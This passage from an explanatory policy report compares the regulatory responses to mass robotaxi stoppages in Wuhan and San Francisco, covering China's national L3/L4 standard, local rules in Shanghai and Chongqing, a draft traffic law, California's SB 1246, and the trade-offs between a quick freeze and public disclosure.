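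The standard also requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Assessors will review the manufacturer's safety management and safety documents, and independent organisations will then test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads.

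In a situation like the one in Wuhan, the rule might work as follows:

1. The car notices that it has lost its link to the company, or that nobody is answering.
2. Its onboard software judges whether it can continue safely with its own sensors and maps.
3. If it can, it drives on, at least to a suitable stopping place.
4. If it cannot, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre that suits the road.

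Whether the rule would have kept the expressways clear depends on the final step. Ji Xuehong, who directs an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, told the Economic Information Daily that the standard requires cars to pull over rather than stop in the middle of the road. But he was mainly discussing Level 3 cars, and according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the February draft allowed either controlled deceleration or a safe stop at the roadside. A robotaxi on an elevated road without a shoulder might still be allowed to stop in its lane. It would be harder to justify a hundred robotaxis doing so because of one lost connection, since a competent driver would keep driving after losing phone signal.

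The rule could also apply to what happened in San Francisco. Waymo's connections apparently worked, but an answer that arrives ten minutes late could reasonably count as failed assistance. If it does, a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out would have to decide for itself when to cross, which is close to what Waymo's later software update is meant to do.

The standard may take years to reach every robotaxi. Two earlier Chinese standards, on cybersecurity and software updates, apply only to new types of vehicle seeking approval. If regulators phase this one in the same way, older models could stay in service after July 2027 without meeting it.

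Companies affected by the freeze welcomed the standard. A Pony AI manager told the Economic Information Daily that it began a stage of large-scale market access for Level 4 cars, and Gu Gongyao, a vice-president of Momenta, expected it to raise the bar for the whole industry. Both companies have an interest in a single national test because it could make expanding to new cities easier.

### Local rules and a draft traffic law

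Shanghai has gone further on recovering stopped cars. Its testing and demonstration rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. One person can hardly attend to two stranded cars at once, so a company with 100 cars stopped across the city would need close to 100 people on standby. Few companies are likely to keep that many, so the rule would be hard to meet in a mass stoppage.

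The same rules call for one remote safety officer per car, which the authorities can relax to one for every three. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, requires at least one for every three cars. California's legislators considered that ratio for remote staff but dropped it. No ratio helps if the officers lose contact with the cars. Chongqing's driverless vehicle law, in force since 1 November, has the same weakness, since it provides for safety officers to take over a car through a cloud platform.

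The national legislature is considering a bigger change, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with nine articles on automated vehicles. The revision had its first reading on 25 August and was still a draft in late November. One article would allow the authorities to suspend or ban an automated driving system that endangers road safety, and to require a recall. Others would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations that happen while the system is driving, and give police access to a car's data after a crash. If the revision passes, the authorities could base a future suspension on a published national rule written for automated vehicles.

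Crash victims may already have a way to obtain company data. On 7 September, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets courts order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete driving records when a judge needs them to establish the cause of a crash. A motorist who hit a stopped Apollo Go car and sued could in principle ask for the records. Because the guidance concerns crashes, it probably would not help a passenger who was only stuck on an expressway for two hours.

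### The two responses side by side

The table compares the two responses and counts days from each outage.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | CPUC judge's questions, day 17 | Local investigation under way by day 2, ministries' meeting on day 14 |
| Service in the city | Waymo paused it for about a day | Suspended for about four months |
| Limits on other companies | None | No new Level 4 licences for about three months, according to unnamed sources |
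| Legal form | Published questions, regulations, letters and a statute | Unpublished freeze, published national standard and local rules |
| Public record | Company filings, dispatch records, hearing testimony | Short police notice, no report on the cause |
| Main new rule | SB 1246, in force from July 2028 | GB 44721-2026, in force from July 2027 |

China restricted robotaxis more quickly than California did, but the situation in Wuhan was also more urgent. By the morning after the San Francisco blackout, there was little left for an emergency order to stop. In Wuhan, nobody outside Baidu and the investigation knew whether the fault could recur the next day. California acted faster when it saw a continuing danger, as with the freeway order in November.

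The rules took longer in both places, and much of the work on them predated the outages. California had passed its 30-second rule for emergency calls in 2024. The governor signed SB 1246 into law 284 days after the blackout. China issued its standard 121 days after the Wuhan outage, but its drafters had started the year before. The Chinese standard will take effect a year earlier than SB 1246.

The measures differ more clearly in breadth. China's freeze immediately stopped every Level 4 company from expanding, whether or not its cars had failed this way. California's SB 1246 also covers the whole industry but gives companies until 2028 to prepare. The state's harshest measure, the freeway order, applied only to Waymo.

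The two parts of the Chinese response differ greatly in legal form. The standard went through two public consultations and has a published text with a start date. The freeze has no known published order, so companies and passengers could not look up its legal basis, the conditions for lifting it or any way to appeal. In California, even the decisions that went against San Francisco came with written reasons that the city's lawyers could contest.

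Much more information has become public about the San Francisco stoppages than about the Wuhan outage. Waymo withheld how long its cars stood still, but a judge's questions led to the release of figures for stops, cars and retrievals, and the city responded with its own dispatch records. The Chinese authorities have released nothing comparable, and the cause of the outage remains unpublished. A planned national standard would have companies report safety events to a government platform, but its published outline does not mention making those reports public, whereas SB 1246 requires a public summary.

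California's rules mainly cover how the company responds after a car stops: how soon someone answers, how soon a technician leaves and whom the company must tell. China's national standard mainly regulates the car itself, and if it works, fewer cars will need rescuing. Each approach covers a gap in the other, because a car that copes well without a connection can still break down in front of an ambulance, and a technician who leaves at once still has to get through traffic.

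### A strict China and a lenient United States?

China seems to have cracked down while the United States let Waymo carry on. Apollo Go faced a long suspension in Wuhan, but no American agency took Waymo's cars off the road after the blackout. Later in the year, California approved a larger area for Waymo on 14 August, whereas Apollo Go was only regaining parts of a city it had already served.

California and China were both allowing robotaxi services to expand again by August. China's freeze lasted about three months and left every service outside Wuhan running, and in September nine central agencies adopted a plan for the large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. California was stricter than China on disclosure. Waymo had to answer a judge's questions on the record and face city supervisors in public, while Baidu faced no comparable public questioning.

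Part of the difference also comes from the cause being known in San Francisco but not in Wuhan. Any regulator has good reason to keep a service closed while it does not know why a hundred cars stopped. California also suspended a whole company, Cruise, in 2023. The two suspensions might have been much closer in length if both causes had been known, or neither. Two events are too few to separate the effect of national policy from circumstances like these.

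### The case for each approach

The best argument for China's freeze is that other companies might have had the same weakness. If several fleets stop whenever they lose contact with their servers, a failure at one means the others could fail the same way, and it makes sense to pause growth while each city checks. The pause also disrupted little for passengers, because existing services outside Wuhan kept running.

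However, the freeze could only limit the problem. If a company had 1,000 cars and planned to add 300, the freeze would have kept a fleetwide failure from stopping 1,300 cars, but the failure could still have stopped the original 1,000. Only the local reviews could make those cars safer, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Secrecy also weakens the case for the Chinese authorities' response. Unless officials told them privately what fault stopped Baidu's cars, engineers at Pony AI or WeRide could not check their own systems for it. The only evidence Wuhan residents have that the problem is fixed is that the cars are back.

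California's approach is better on this point. Other companies, researchers and city officials can read how a surge of confirmation requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff and ask whether another fleet would cope. Legislators also revised SB 1246 in public, so companies know what the law will require and had a chance to argue against it.

The drawback of California's approach was delay. Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again in July 2026, before the new law existed. The following month, the state expanded the company's territory, and neither agency considered the blackout in that decision. A temporary limit on Waymo's growth in San Francisco, with published conditions for lifting it, would have been far less disruptive than Wuhan's four-month shutdown and would have given the company a reason to release the missing figures sooner.
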